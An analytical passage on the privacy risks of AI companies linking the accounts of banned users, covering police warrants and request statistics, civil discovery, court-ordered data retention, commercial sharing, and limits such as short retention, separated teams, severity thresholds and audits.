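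Public pressure also mostly favours a longer list. A manager who leaves an offence off it may have to explain that decision after a tragedy, while innocent users who lose their privacy may never find out. OpenAI has already expanded some of its monitoring. It made its criteria for police referrals more flexible after the June 2025 ban, and in October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations with people who keep fixating on hurting someone. Both changes may be sensible, and neither shows that OpenAI has misused its system for finding returning users, but they do show that a company can expand a list of serious offences without outside approval.

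### Police and court demands

Anyone with the legal power to demand data can ask for whatever a developer has stored. Pfefferkorn (2025) sums this up as "if you keep it, they will come" in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*.

Her example is the first publicly known US federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. An undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations was chatting with the administrator of several child abuse sites, who described his use of ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. The government did not know his name, so it asked OpenAI who had entered those prompts. It also asked for the person's other conversations, names, addresses and payment data. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, and the authorities have arrested a suspect. The prompts seem to have been unrelated to the crimes, as Gizmodo's *DHS asks OpenAI to unmask user behind ChatGPT prompts*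 notes.

Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, thinks this warrant was properly narrow because only one account was likely to have received those exact answers. She worries about broader "reverse" warrants that cover everyone who entered a certain prompt. Google faced a similar problem with geofence warrants, which demand information about every phone near a place at a certain time. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) reports that these grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply.

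The FBI has also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, the chatbot made by xAI.

OpenAI reports that the government requests it received rose from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 309 in the second half of 2025, and then to 794 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic received far fewer.

| Requests received | Account details | Conversations | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
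| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and they exclude US national security requests, which companies can report only in broad ranges. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over data for 146 of the 224 requests for account details, which covered 307 accounts.

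Most requests are for account details such as names, email addresses and payment information. Developers use the same details to link accounts. In the US, the police can often get them with a subpoena, which is easier to obtain than a warrant. If OpenAI had recorded that one person owned five accounts, a single request might expose all five. Without that record, the police could link the accounts only if they already knew about the others.

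Conversations have stronger protection, but the legal basis for it is unsettled. Pfefferkorn argues that the Stored Communications Act covers prompts and answers and requires a warrant for them. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. If other judges agree with her, users will have to rely more on the Constitution and company policy for protection. Their conversations could also become easier to obtain in private lawsuits, because the Act, where it applies, generally stops companies from giving the contents of messages to civil litigants.

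OpenAI (2026) published instructions in April for lawyers who want user data for civil cases. The company promises to notify users first where the law allows. A husband in a divorce or an employer suing a former worker could strongly want to know about the other party's second account.

Courts can also make a developer keep data it would otherwise delete. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to retain chats that users had deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as possible evidence in a copyright case. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the court's reasoning that people who used ChatGPT to get round the newspaper's paywall might be more likely to delete their chats. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, called the publishers' demand "sweeping and unnecessary", according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*.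 OpenAI's duty to store newly deleted chats ended that September, but it had to keep those it had already saved, and users who had deleted their chats for privacy had no say in the dispute.

### Sharing and commercial use

When a developer shares a link with another company, it loses control over how that company uses it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already cooperate against industrial copying through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group they founded with Microsoft. Information about a reseller's servers reveals little about ordinary people, but the companies could use the same channels to exchange the phone numbers of people banned for other reasons. Each company might then treat another's guess as confirmation of its own.

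Advertisers also value links between accounts, because they want to know when the person reading on a phone is the same one who shops on a laptop. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents about its advertising and its handling of personal and health data, Xinhua reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. The subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, and there is no evidence that OpenAI uses its ban-evasion records to target advertisements. But a company that sells advertising has a reason to use such records this way that a company funded only by subscriptions does not.

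### Comparing the limits

Keeping data only briefly is the best protection against police and court demands, because a developer cannot hand over data it no longer has. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) makes the related point that what governments can get depends on what companies keep and whether they can connect it to a particular user. A developer could compare a newcomer's phone number with its list of banned users and, if nothing matched, keep no record of the comparison. Retention limits can fail if the authorities ask a developer to preserve data before its deletion date. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received seven such requests, covering 29 accounts, while the authorities sought the legal power to obtain the data.

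**Separating teams** gives users little protection against a warrant, but it makes commercial use of account links harder. OpenAI said that only a "small, audited" legal and security team could access the deleted chats it had to keep. It could apply the same rule to account links. Technical separation is stronger than a rule because managers can easily change a rule. For example, the safety and billing teams could each turn card numbers into codes with a different secret key. The same card would then have two unrelated codes, and nobody could join the two databases without both keys.

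**A severity threshold** protects more people than any other limit, because it keeps most banned users off the list. It is also the easiest limit to weaken, because the meaning of "serious harm" can expand to include fraud, then spam, then sharing a subscription. A developer would find it harder to expand the definition if it published which offences qualify and notified users before adding more.

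**Outside audits** can reveal whether the other limits work, though they do not prevent misuse by themselves. EFF wants AI companies to fight bulk demands in court, notify users before complying with any demand, and publish regular counts of demands. Users can check the counts, but only an auditor with access to the system can tell whether staff really delete old links or use them for something else. The auditor could detect function creep without reading anyone's conversations, by comparing the offences that trigger a search now with those that did a year earlier.
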